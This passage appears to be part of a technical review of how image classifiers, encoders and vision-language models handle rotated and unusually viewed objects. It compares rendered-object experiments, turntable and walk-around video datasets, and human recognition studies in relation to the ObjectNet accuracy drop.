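Abbas and Deny then turned objects about all three axes at once, on a grey background. Accuracy was 6 to 16.5 points lower than for turns about a single axis. Shrinking the objects as well brought the loss relative to upright objects to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the combined accuracy well:

$$a_{\text{turned and small}} \approx a_{\text{turned}} \times a_{\text{small}}.$$

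A network that recognises 80% of turned objects and 60% of small ones would recognise about 48% of objects that are both turned and small.

This rule helps with the disagreement over ObjectNet, where the objects are often both turned and small. A network that scores 90% on upright objects and loses 29.5 points, the average drop, when they are turned keeps about two thirds of its accuracy. Results on the pasted pictures made by Fatima and colleagues suggest that a ResNet-50 keeps about 58% of its accuracy when the object is 64 pixels wide. Multiplying the two fractions gives 39%, which would take a network from 72% on ImageNet to 28% on ObjectNet, close to the 29% that ResNet-152 scored.

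The close match is partly luck, because nobody has measured how large ObjectNet's objects typically are, and a ResNet-152 probably loses more accuracy from rotation than the average of 38 networks. The calculation also attributes none of the loss to rooms, class names or hands. But it shows that pose and framing could each remove a large part of the accuracy, so both camps may be right about the cause they propose. Pose's share of the 40 to 45 points also depends on the order of the calculation. Rotation removes about 24 points if it is applied first, and about 14 if it is applied after the change in size.

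### Average accuracy and accuracy at the worst pose

A network can be right about most views of an object and still fail on some. If $c_i(v)$ is 1 when the network names object $i$ correctly in view $v$ and 0 when it doesn't, then over $N$ objects and $V$ views the two measures are

$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} c_i(v), \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_v c_i(v).$$

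Suppose two networks each see ten objects from 20 angles. The first misidentifies each object from one angle. The second correctly identifies eight objects from every angle and the other two from none.

| | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the worst view |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 95% | 0% |
| Second network | 80% | 80% |

Ollikka and colleagues chose 51 objects that Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the network with the smallest average loss, recognised upright. They rendered each object in 180 random rotations, and the network recognised only six of the objects in every rotation. Its accuracy at the worst of the 180 rotations for each object was therefore about 12%.

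The worst view matters to someone building a robot because the robot may encounter it. ObjectNet's rotations are chosen at random, so its score is an average over poses, and a high failure rate at the worst pose doesn't explain a drop in that average. Papers on unusual poses often report worst-pose and average figures together.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) measured both in *ViewFool*. For each of 100 detailed 3D models, they trained a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's appearance from pictures and can then draw it from new angles. A search program tried camera positions and shifted towards those where the classifier made mistakes. It looked for a region of such views, so that a small error in placing a real camera would not matter. The table gives the share of views that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

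| What the camera could change | Random views | Views from the bad region | Centre of the bad region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 38% | 55% | 67% |
| Angle only | 52% | 84% | 96% |
| Both | 54% | 89% | 98% |

On ordinary views from around and above the objects, the same network was wrong about 19% of the time. Its error rate was roughly 33 points higher at random angles, close to the average loss Abbas and Deny found. However, the ordinary views came from the original 3D models and the random ones from the reconstructions.

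The 98% figure depends on the search, which tried about 5,000 views per object. With that many attempts, it would find a bad view for almost any network that makes occasional mistakes, much as trying 324 crops finds a good one. The 89% figure is harder to dismiss, because the bad regions were wide enough that someone walking around the object could enter one by accident. They typically extended about 22 degrees either side of the centre in one angle, though only 3 to 7 degrees in the other two.

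Dong and colleagues used these regions to build ImageNet-V, which has 10,000 pictures of the 100 objects on white backgrounds. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The search had targeted a ResNet-50, so these scores don't measure average accuracy over all poses or the other networks' worst cases. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) later used such views for training in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*.

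### Errors without unfamiliar views

Networks also make errors on some views when their training covered every kind of view. For *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million pictures of objects in 11 categories. They drew camera and light settings evenly from their whole range, so no angle was rare or tied to a particular class. Networks trained on these pictures made errors throughout the range, with no clear concentration on upside-down objects or odd viewpoints.

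Madan and colleagues then started from pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly and searched nearby camera and light settings for errors. Moving the camera caused an error in 71% of cases, with an average move of 1.83% of its range. Changing only the light caused an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. For a vision transformer, the camera search found an error in 85% of cases.

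Photographers' habits can't explain these errors, because no photographers were involved. The even coverage seems to have removed the extra errors on unusual poses but left small pockets of error everywhere. That supports the idea that narrow training data causes the average drop in accuracy on turned objects, while failures at the worst view have some further cause. The networks were right on only about 75% of new pictures to begin with, because the objects had no surface texture and could appear anywhere in the frame. Many of the correct answers may therefore have been only narrowly correct. A network trained on ordinary photographs might have fewer such pockets.

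### Do the renderings mislead the networks?

The main objection to all these experiments is that they use renderings instead of photographs. Networks trained on photographs may misclassify renderings because of odd shadows or surfaces that look like plastic, and those errors would not be evidence of how the networks handle real fire engines.

The upright controls are the best evidence against blaming the rendering style, which would have hurt accuracy on upright objects too. Inception-v3 correctly classified 83% of Alcorn and colleagues' renderings when the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet's photographs. In Abbas and Deny's control, with rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, ResNet-50 scored 93%, and all 38 networks did better than on ImageNet. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022)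 follows the same logic by using only objects that networks recognise easily in their usual pose and under good light.

The controls are weaker than they look, because the researchers chose objects that would pass them. Alcorn and colleagues kept the best 30 of about 100 3D models, and Abbas and Deny dropped any on which ResNet-50 scored below 90% upright. This selection raises the upright scores and could slightly exaggerate the loss from rotation, since an object that passed by luck has an inflated upright score. Selection by one network can't explain why 37 others also lost accuracy, but the results apply to objects that are easy to recognise upright, and ObjectNet's French presses are not easy to recognise even in that position.

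A control at 0 degrees also can't show that a rendering is equally realistic at 90 degrees. 3D modellers probably spend more effort on a truck's bonnet than on its underside. Checking this requires evidence from real objects. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and posed their 3D models to match. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings matched to photographs of unusual views. It correctly classified about 45% of those matched to photographs that looked like typical ImageNet pictures, so the models were, if anything, easier to recognise than the real objects.

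Dong and colleagues filmed eight real objects with a phone, each around the worst view their program had found, and took 100 frames. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe. It classified every frame of the eighth correctly. That object was an orange, which looks nearly the same from every side, so the failures seem to depend on the view. However, eight objects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and these were again worst views.

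*OOD-CV-v2* (2023) sorts natural photographs, rather than renderings, by the one factor that differs from the training pictures, such as pose, texture or weather. Each factor reduced the performance of convolutional networks and transformers by similar amounts. Photographs are more realistic, but the dataset shares ObjectNet's problem that the turned objects are different objects from the familiar ones.

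### Vision-language models

Most of the networks in these studies date from 2022 or earlier. Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models that were current in 2024, using renderings without backgrounds. For each picture, the model chose between the correct name and a mistake that EfficientNet-L2 had made or nearly made, so guessing would score 50%.

The five image classifiers in the study were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best of them, from the SWAG family, fell to 70.1% on rotated ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 models, Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 and Google's SigLIP also lost a lot of accuracy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, scoring 97.7% on the rotated objects, about the same as people with unlimited time.

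Nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that EfficientNet-L2 had got wrong, which biases the test against similar networks. On the rest, SWAG still scored only 82%. Gemini's result shows that rotation need not cause errors in a general-purpose model, at least when it has only two names to choose from. Google has not published enough about Gemini's training to explain why it handled rotation better than its rivals. All of these models have since had several successors, so these 2024 scores are a poor guide to current systems.

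Results from 2025 mostly concern the image encoders inside such models. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, rendered everyday objects from many angles and found that a fine-tuned CLIP was much less accurate on the hardest views than on the easiest. Some drop is inevitable when views are ranked by difficulty, but accuracy on the hard views recovered considerably when a second program generated other views of the object and gave CLIP the most typical-looking one. CLIP could therefore recognise many of these objects from a different angle.

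*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested encoders on matching image content across views rather than naming objects. Performance typically fell as the camera moved away from the reference views, even for DINOv3, a recent Meta encoder that was generally the best. SigLIP 2, whose largest version gets 88% on ObjectNet's overlap classes, degraded substantially at extreme viewpoints. A high ObjectNet score therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder represents an object the same way from all sides, though a model may be able to name the object without doing so.

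Searches for worst-case views still find images that mislead vision-language models. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used single photographs to generate versions with the object moved or turned, and found some that misled several models. They reproduced the effect with physical objects. Like *ViewFool*, the study shows that misleading views exist but doesn't measure how often a user would meet one.

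### What would settle the question

The rendered objects are mostly vehicles and street furniture, while ObjectNet consists of household objects. Only six of Abbas and Deny's 17 objects fall into ObjectNet's overlap classes: three chairs, a park bench, a mountain bike and a table lamp. A better experiment would photograph about 100 household objects from those classes, each upright and in ObjectNet's 50 rotations, on a stand with the same lighting, background and distance. That would take roughly 5,000 photographs, a tenth as many as ObjectNet contains. Each object would serve as its own control, so differences between objects of the same class, such as two teapots, would not affect the comparison.

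Taking every photograph at two distances would show whether the effects of rotation and size multiply for real objects as they do for rendered ones. Scanning the same objects and rendering them in the same poses would show how far to trust the existing results. If networks trained on ImageNet lost 25 points or more from rotation alone at a normal size, Barbu and colleagues would be right that pose is a major cause of the drop. A loss of 5 or 10 points would mean that framing and the other differences caused most of it. Testing current vision-language models on the same photographs, with all 113 names to choose from, would show whether Gemini still scores near-perfectly when the test is harder.

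## What turntable and video datasets show about real objects

Renderings give exact control over an object's angle, but the objects are artificial, while turntable pictures and walk-around videos show real ones. A turntable is a motorised plate that turns an object in front of a fixed camera, and in a walk-around video a person circles the object with a phone. Both methods show the same physical object from dozens of known angles. If a network recognises a mug with its handle on the left but not with its handle at the back, the mug's shape and colour can't be the reason, because they are the same in both pictures. ObjectNet's photographs of different mugs don't allow that comparison.

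Turning an object on a turntable changes which sides the lamps light but keeps the background the same, whereas filming while walking round it changes the background but not the light on the object. An error on a turntable image could therefore come from new shadows, and an error on a video from the new background.

### Toys on a plate, then phones

| Dataset | Year | Objects | Classes | Angles | Background |
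|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | 1996 | 100 | One object per class | 72 in a full turn | Black |
| NORB | 2004 | 50 toys | 5 | 18 in a full turn, from 9 heights | Blank |
| ALOI | 2005 | 1,000 | Few objects per class | 72 in a full turn | Plain |
| iLab-20M | 2016 | 704 toys | 15 | 8 turns, 11 cameras | Printed satellite pictures |
| CO3D | 2021 | About 19,000 | 50 | Full circle | Real places |
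| MVImgNet | 2023 | About 219,000 | 238 | Half or full circle | Real places |
| uCO3D | 2025 | Over 170,000 | Over 1,000 | Full circle | Real places |

Ali Borji, who later drew boxes around the objects in ObjectNet's images, helped build iLab-20M. Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?*, criticised the older collections for their lack of variety. COIL-100 has only one telephone and one mug, so a researcher can't tell whether a result holds for mugs in general or only for that one. NORB's makers painted their toys a uniform colour and photographed them in black and white.

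iLab-20M contains pictures of toy vehicles on a plate that turned 45 degrees at a time under an arch of 11 cameras. Eight rotations, 11 cameras, five lighting conditions and three focus settings gave 1,320 pictures of each toy on each background. The backgrounds were satellite pictures printed to the scale of the toys, with boats on water and cars on roads. The released version has almost 22 million images, according to *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* (2016). The RGB-D Object Dataset has 300 household objects in 51 categories, each filmed through a full turn from three camera heights, according to *Pose Augmentation* (2020).

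Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues (2021) later used phone videos instead of a turntable to build CO3D, the dataset introduced in *Common Objects in 3D*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to put an object on a solid surface and film it while walking in a full circle around it. Software calculated the camera's position in 100 frames of each video from how points in the scene moved. The team discarded the 18% of videos in which this tracking was inaccurate.

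For *MVImgNet* (2023), Yu, Xu and colleagues had about 1,000 collectors film objects for about ten seconds each. Each object had to fill more than 15% of the picture. Only 65 of the dataset's 238 classes are also in ImageNet. Yu and colleagues have since released a larger version with about 520,000 objects in 515 categories. *UnCommon Objects in 3D* (2025) introduced uCO3D, whose videos came from Mechanical Turk workers.

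Despite its name, ObjectNet3D is unrelated to ObjectNet, the set of randomised photographs that Barbu and colleagues collected. ObjectNet3D records the poses of objects from about 100 categories, and *Unsupervised Learning of Category-Level 3D Pose from Object-Centric Videos* (2024) discusses it as a resource for estimating pose.

### Measuring consistency across angles

Let $c_i(v)$ again be 1 if a model names object $i$ correctly from angle $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ objects, accuracy by angle is the share that the model names from that angle:

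$$A(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(v).$$

Plotting this over a full turn shows which sides are hard, but not whether the same objects fail each time. Accuracy at the worst view, introduced earlier for rendered objects, is the share that the model names from every angle, written here as $S_{\text{every}}$. Its counterpart is the share that the model names from at least one angle:

$$ S_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_v c_i(v).$$

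$S_{\text{any}} - S_{\text{every}}$ is the share of objects that a model can name from some sides but not others, so the angle makes the difference for them. If the model can't name an object from any side, the object itself is probably hard for it.

In this invented example, two models each see four objects from the front, right, back and left. The table lists the angles from which each model names each object correctly.

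| Object | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | Front, right | All four |
| Iron | Front, right | All four |
| Shoe | Back, left | None |
| Teapot | Back, left | None |

Both models are right 8 times out of 16, and both are 50% accurate from each of the four angles, so a plot of accuracy by angle is identical for the two. But model A names none of the objects correctly from all four angles, while model B does so for half of them. After naming an object correctly from one angle, model A is right from another angle one time in three, and model B is always right. Model A might still be better for a robot that can look again from another side, provided the robot can tell which answers to trust.

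$S_{\text{every}}$ also falls as the test includes more angles. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would name 66% of objects correctly from all of 8 angles but only 2.5% from all of 72. Errors at neighbouring angles are usually correlated, so the real decline is slower, but results from datasets with different numbers of angles are still not comparable. $S_{\text{any}}$ rises as angles are added. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, compares accuracy at a random orientation with accuracy at any of 12. Some of that gap would appear even if orientation didn't matter, because the second measure allows 12 attempts instead of one.

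Researchers can also compare the features $f(v)$ that a model's image encoder produces, without asking the model to name anything. The usual measure of similarity between two views is the cosine of the angle between their lists of features:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{f(u)\cdot f(v)}{\lVert f(u)\rVert\,\lVert f(v)\rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

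### ImageNet networks and real objects that turn

*Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) tested ImageNet-trained networks on videos of objects held in front of iCub, a humanoid robot. Recognition failed at regular intervals as an object rotated. Mugs and soap dispensers, which mostly stand on tables in ImageNet, went unrecognised when they tilted away from the vertical. Because the videos show the same objects seconds apart, they are good evidence that tilting causes errors outside computer graphics. The analysis was qualitative, however, so it gives no error rate for each angle. The paper also attributes part of the networks' poor performance to the size of the objects in the frame, which fits what later studies found about framing.

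Yu and colleagues tested models on MVImgNet, a much larger set. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 53.1% on its test frames, and DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, scored 48.8%. Adding multiview frames to the training data raised both scores a lot, as a later section discusses. It is hard to say how much viewpoint lowered the original scores, because the objects may be small in the frame and most of the classes don't exist in ImageNet.

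Yu and colleagues also measured consistency by the variance of the network's confidence, which was 0.207 for the ResNet-50. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so if this figure described single objects, the network's confidence would typically have to swing between almost 0 and almost 1 within a ten-second video. It seems more likely that the figure mixes differences between objects with differences between angles, which researchers collect multiview data to separate.

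Walk-around videos also seem to be a milder test than unusual poses. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on CO3D and on rendered objects. The CLIP models did about as well on CO3D as on ImageNet, but were less accurate on the renderings. CLIP apparently recognises an upright object filmed by a circling camera more reliably than an object that has tipped over, though the switch from photographs to renderings may also have lowered its accuracy.

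### Views where the features change quickly

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for the difficult angles in nine encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They used CO3D and a set of 8,200 rendered household products. For each view $v$, they calculated how much the features differ on average from those of the neighbouring views $N(v)$:

$$\text{instability}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} \bigl(1 - s(u,v)\bigr).$$

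A view counted as unstable if its score was in the top 3% for that encoder. A clustering program then split the unstable views into two groups. One group contains accidental views, in which the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape, as with a frying pan seen edge-on. The other contains views that were probably rare in the encoder's training data.

The table gives accuracy on CO3D. For the first column of scores, CLIP picked the closest class name. For the other two, the researchers trained a new last layer on the encoder's features, using objects that were not in the test.

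| Kind of view | CLIP, class names | CLIP, new last layer | SigLIP, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 78.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Unusual | 68.5% | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| Accidental | 48.4% | 77.5% | 81.2% |

CLIP lost 10 points of accuracy on unusual views when it matched pictures to class names, but less than 4 with a new last layer. Its features still held most of the information about the object's class, but the comparison with class names didn't use it. Accidental views hide the object's shape, which no model can fully make up for, and they lowered every encoder's accuracy by 12 points or more even with a new last layer.

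The encoders agreed more on which views were accidental than on which were unusual. On average, 52% of the views that either of two encoders classed as accidental were classed that way by both, compared with only 12% for unusual views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues conclude that accidental views come from the object's geometry, while unusual ones also depend on how each model was trained. This supports the idea that changing the training data can fix only some errors.

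The unstable views in CO3D also include blurred frames, frames where something blocks the object, and upside-down videos, so the losses don't come from viewpoint alone. Unstable views are also rare by definition. If accuracy is 30 points lower on 3% of views than on the rest, average accuracy falls by less than one point. A model could therefore have high average accuracy on walk-around videos and still fail regularly at particular angles.

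### Larger changes of angle

The 2025 study *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* measured how encoders cope as the camera moves further away. The researchers took 15 classes from MVImgNet, including sofas, microwaves, toy dragons and broccoli, and chose seven frames per object, at 0 to 90 degrees from the first frame in steps of 15. They calculated the angle between two camera positions from the rotation matrix $R$ that turns one into the other:

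$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\operatorname{trace}(R) - 1}{2}\right),$$

where the trace is the sum of the three numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

The researchers split some of the frames into small patches and stored each patch's features with a label, such as "sofa" or "background". The program then labelled each patch of a frame from a new angle using the labels of the 30 most similar stored patches. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and averaged over the classes. A perfect prediction scores 1.

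In the easy setting, the program stored frames at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and tested the angles in between. In the extreme setting, it stored only the frames at 0 degrees and tested all the others.

| Encoder | Easy | Extreme | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

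Scores fell for all seven encoders as the angle grew, with the largest drops between 15 and 30 degrees, and then levelled off. Only TIPS, a Google model trained on pictures with captions, lost more than a tenth of its starting score in a single step. DINOv3 and DINOv2, which are trained on pictures alone, lost the least, but the original DINO lost more than CLIP. The researchers suggest that matching pictures to text may preserve less detail about an object's parts.

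The comparison between the easy and extreme settings somewhat overstates the effect of distance, because the extreme setting also stores fewer kinds of view. Some of the errors come from the labels. For example, the reference outlines for beds leave out headboards and neighbouring beds. Angles are measured from wherever the person began filming, so the study can't show whether front views are easier than side views. An encoder that produces a worse outline may still name the object correctly. It can confuse a few patches of a sofa's arm with the wall and still recognise the sofa.

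### Why pose information need not cause errors

An encoder's features may change with the viewing angle because they record the angle as well as the object, which is not necessarily a fault. Suppose an encoder describes each picture with two numbers. A mug is (3, 0) from the front and (3, 2) from the side, and a teapot is (−3, 0) from the front and (−3, 2) from the side. A last layer that uses only the first number can tell the mug from the teapot at both angles, even though the cosine similarity between the two views of the mug is only 0.83. Another layer could recover the angle from the second number.

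More generally, suppose the features are the sum of a part $a$ that depends on the object and a part $b_v$ that depends on the angle. The last layer chooses class $j$ over class $k$ when

$$(w_j - w_k)\cdot(a + b_v) + (\beta_j - \beta_k) > 0,$$

where $w$ and $\beta$ are its weights and constant terms. If $(w_j - w_k)\cdot b_v = 0$ for every angle and every pair of classes, the angle has no effect on the answer. Trouble starts when the training pictures tie an angle to a class, as with plates photographed from above, because the last layer then gains by giving the angle some weight. Real features don't split into two parts this neatly, so this only illustrates the principle.

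Borji and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features from two layers of AlexNet, using four types of toy from iLab-20M. Both layers were good at telling the types apart, but the earlier one retained much more information about how the team had photographed the toy. The classifiers identified which of eight turntable positions a toy was in 77% of the time, and which of 11 cameras took the picture 62% of the time. These figures may be too high, because the random split could put pictures of the same toy in both the training and test sets.

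Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, extended the question to modern encoders. They tested 31 trained models from 10 families on 125 objects, including household goods, toys and industrial parts. They rendered each object from 162 known angles. Given a new picture of the object, the program ranked the 162 views by how similar their features were to the picture's. If the encoder's features contain pose information, the top-ranked views should show the object in nearly the same pose. The researchers scored the similarity of two poses as

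$$s^* = 1 - \frac{d}{\pi},$$

where $d$ is the angle in radians of the smallest rotation that takes one pose to the other. For symmetrical objects, they used the smallest such angle among poses that look the same.

When the new picture was also a rendering, an average of 8% of the five top-ranked views were more than 90 degrees from the right pose. With real photographs, the figure was 44%. Two uniformly random rotations are more than 90 degrees apart 82% of the time, so the encoders' features probably contain a lot of information about pose even for photographs. However, symmetrical objects make the task easier than that comparison implies. Most of these models were not trained on pose, and many were trained in ways that reward ignoring changes to the picture.

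In 22 of the 31 models, the pose signal on renderings was strongest about 45% of the way through the network, and it was almost never strongest in the final layer. On photographs, the best layer was usually later. This resembles AlexNet's pattern, though the final layers still held a lot of pose information. Model size made little difference. On a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters scored 0.777 on photographs and a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion scored 0.771, a difference within the noise.

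Yeasmin and colleagues did not test whether the models name objects correctly, so *PoseBench* can't show which of them classify consistently. They also cropped each picture to the object and ignored patches outside its outline, which removes most of the framing problems found in ObjectNet. A model that does well on *PoseBench* could still fail to recognise a small kettle in a cluttered bathroom.

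### What the camera doesn't reach

Most of these datasets keep objects upright, which is their main limitation for explaining ObjectNet. CO3D's workers put each object on a surface and walked round it, so the videos show its sides and some of its top but rarely its underside. The videos mostly test turns about the vertical axis. Alcorn and colleagues found that, with rendered objects, such turns caused fewer errors than tipping or tilting. Singhal and colleagues used only CO3D videos whose views varied enough to cause classification errors, which suggests that many of the others are too easy to test how well a model handles viewpoint.

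These datasets also have few classes. CLIP scored 78.6% on stable CO3D views when choosing among 50 names, whereas ObjectNet's overlap classes offer 113 and ImageNet 1,000. A view that leaves a model undecided between two similar objects doesn't lower its accuracy if only one of them is on the list. The older sets also have plain backgrounds, and iLab-20M's printed scenes match the toys, so neither can show the combined effect of an unfamiliar room and an unfamiliar angle.

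The huge numbers of frames can make results look more certain than they are. If a test has $n$ objects with $m$ frames each, and the correlation between errors on two frames of the same object is $\rho$, it is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent pictures. With 1,000 objects, 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 frames carry about as much information as 1,980 separate photographs. Comparisons between angles are more precise than this suggests, since every object appears at each angle, but an estimate of overall accuracy is not.

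A person can turn a handheld object in any direction. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) describes *Toybox*, which has 12 videos of each object. In each video, a person wearing a camera turns or moves the object at a steady speed for about 20 seconds. Researchers can therefore estimate the pose in every frame, including poses in which a kettle or cup would not stand on a table. But *Toybox* has only 12 classes, and its animals and vehicles are models or toys. The hand also hides part of the object, as in many of ObjectNet's tilted photographs.

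## Do people recognise these objects better than models do?

Classifiers score 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this counts as a failure of the classifiers only if people can still tell what the photographs show. Most people, for example, couldn't name a frying pan seen exactly edge-on either. If people also scored 20 points lower on ObjectNet, about half of the classifiers' drop would be due to the photographs being harder to recognise.

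### The 95% figure

Barbu and colleagues gave a first estimate of human accuracy in 2019 and called it preliminary. Seven annotators identified the objects in ObjectNet photographs and were right about 95% of the time. The photographs they consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of a class, or objects from an angle that hides their shape. The paper doesn't report how many photographs were used, whether the annotators chose from a list, or how the team marked their answers.

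If the figure is right, unrecognisable pictures account for at most about 5 points of the drop. But Borji objects that saying what is in a scene is a different task from labelling one isolated object. An annotator shown a mug beside a keyboard can mention both, while a classifier scored on top-1 accuracy gets a single guess.

While drawing boxes around the objects, Borji also found many that he could recognise only after careful study, and a few that seemed extremely hard, including a tennis racket and a shovel. He calls these observations somewhat anecdotal and asks for a proper measurement of human accuracy on ObjectNet.

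### Grading pictures by how long people need

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, came closer to providing one. The team included four of ObjectNet's authors. They took 2,500 pictures each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, covering 50 classes that the two share, and cropped a square around each object. Online workers saw a picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then a scrambled image to interrupt further processing, and picked one of 50 names for the object. Seven people saw each picture at each of six durations. The team removed 229 pictures, some of them mislabelled or badly cropped, which left 4,771 pictures and about 200,000 answers.

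A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of the viewers named the object. ObjectNet and ImageNet had nearly the same mix of easy and hard pictures, and people did about as well on both. With 10 seconds to look, online workers were right about 90% of the time. In a laboratory check, 12 people viewed 200 of the pictures, and their accuracy at 10 seconds was close to 100%, probably because they were less distracted.

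Models did not match this. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-152 and CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the larger CLIP models, on pictures grouped by minimum viewing time.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-152, ImageNet | ResNet-152, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 93.8% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| 50 ms | 96.4% | 83.8% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| 100 ms | 93.7% | 68.7% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
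| 150 ms | 86.8% | 60.4% | 91.0% | 81.3% |
| 250 ms | 78.5% | 46.0% | 86.0% | 78.2% |
| 10 s | 72.7% | 30.7% | 72.3% | 70.1% |

The pictures in each row are about equally hard for people, so a gap between the two datasets within a row is specific to the model. For ResNet-152, the gap grows from 8 points on the easiest pictures to 42 on the hardest. Cropping had already removed most of the clutter and enlarged the objects, so framing can't explain much of this gap. From ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-152, the gap shrank from 18 points to 8 on the easiest pictures but grew from 28 to 42 on the hardest. CLIP has almost no gap on the hardest pictures, but it misses nearly 30% of them in both datasets, although people in the laboratory recognised almost all of them.

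The equal human scores are partly due to how the team chose the pictures. They kept only ObjectNet photographs in which the cropped object was centred and clear, but took all 50 ImageNet validation pictures of each class. People might do worse on unselected ObjectNet photographs, but models probably would too, so the selection doesn't undermine ResNet-152's gap. A bigger worry is that the team fine-tuned every model except CLIP on ImageNet's training and validation sets, and the ImageNet test pictures came from the validation set. If the two overlapped, ResNet-152's ImageNet scores are too high, though a network that had memorised the answers would be unlikely to score only 73% on the hardest pictures.

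Mayo and colleagues also found no correlation between ImageNet-X's labels, such as pose and lighting, and how long people need to view a picture to recognise it. They did not report viewing times by ObjectNet's assigned rotations, so their study can't show whether people take longer to recognise rotated objects.

### Rotation costs people time

Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, measured how rotation affects people's ability to name drawings. He asked 16 students to name 36 watercolour drawings aloud as fast as they could. Each drawing appeared at six in-plane rotations, 60 degrees apart. The first time through, the students took 129 milliseconds longer on average to name an upside-down drawing than an upright one. In a second experiment with black-and-white outlines, a rotation of 120 degrees added 280 milliseconds. Errors stayed between about 2.5% and 5%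 at every angle in both experiments and did not rise with rotation.

The delay shrank with practice, but only for the drawings people had practised on. In a third experiment, people named one set of objects five times and then switched to a new set, and the effect of rotation was as large as it had been at the start. Results from someone who sees the same teapot from ten angles are therefore a poor guide to how well people recognise an unfamiliar teapot from one angle, so a fair test has to show each person each object only once.

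Jolicoeur suggested that people might mentally turn an object upright before naming it. Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson (1998) later found evidence against this, using an illusion of rotary motion to speed up or slow down mental rotation. The illusion changed how quickly people could say which way a turned object would face if upright, but not how quickly they could name it.

Rotating an object in depth also makes it harder to identify. Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000), in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, found no interaction between rotation in depth and rotation in the picture plane in their first two experiments, so the two effects seem to add up. Rotation also lowers accuracy when people see a picture only briefly. *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998) reports that this effect was larger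 when the wrong options looked similar to the object.

### People and networks on the same renderings

Ollikka and colleagues tested 24 Finnish students, aged 19 to 54, on the same renderings they used to test networks and vision-language models.

The test used 147 renderings of 51 objects without backgrounds. Each object appeared upright and in a rotation that EfficientNet-L2 had recognised, and 45 of them also appeared in a rotation that it had missed. Each person saw each object in only one of these poses. Half of the participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Flickering noise followed, and they then chose between two names. Everyone then repeated the task on the same pictures with no time limit, taking two seconds on average.

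| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
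| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Because guessing scores 50%, these figures make weak performance look better than it is. If an observer recognises a share $k$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest, the score is $k + (1-k)/2$, which gives

$$k = 2 \times \text{score} - 1.$$

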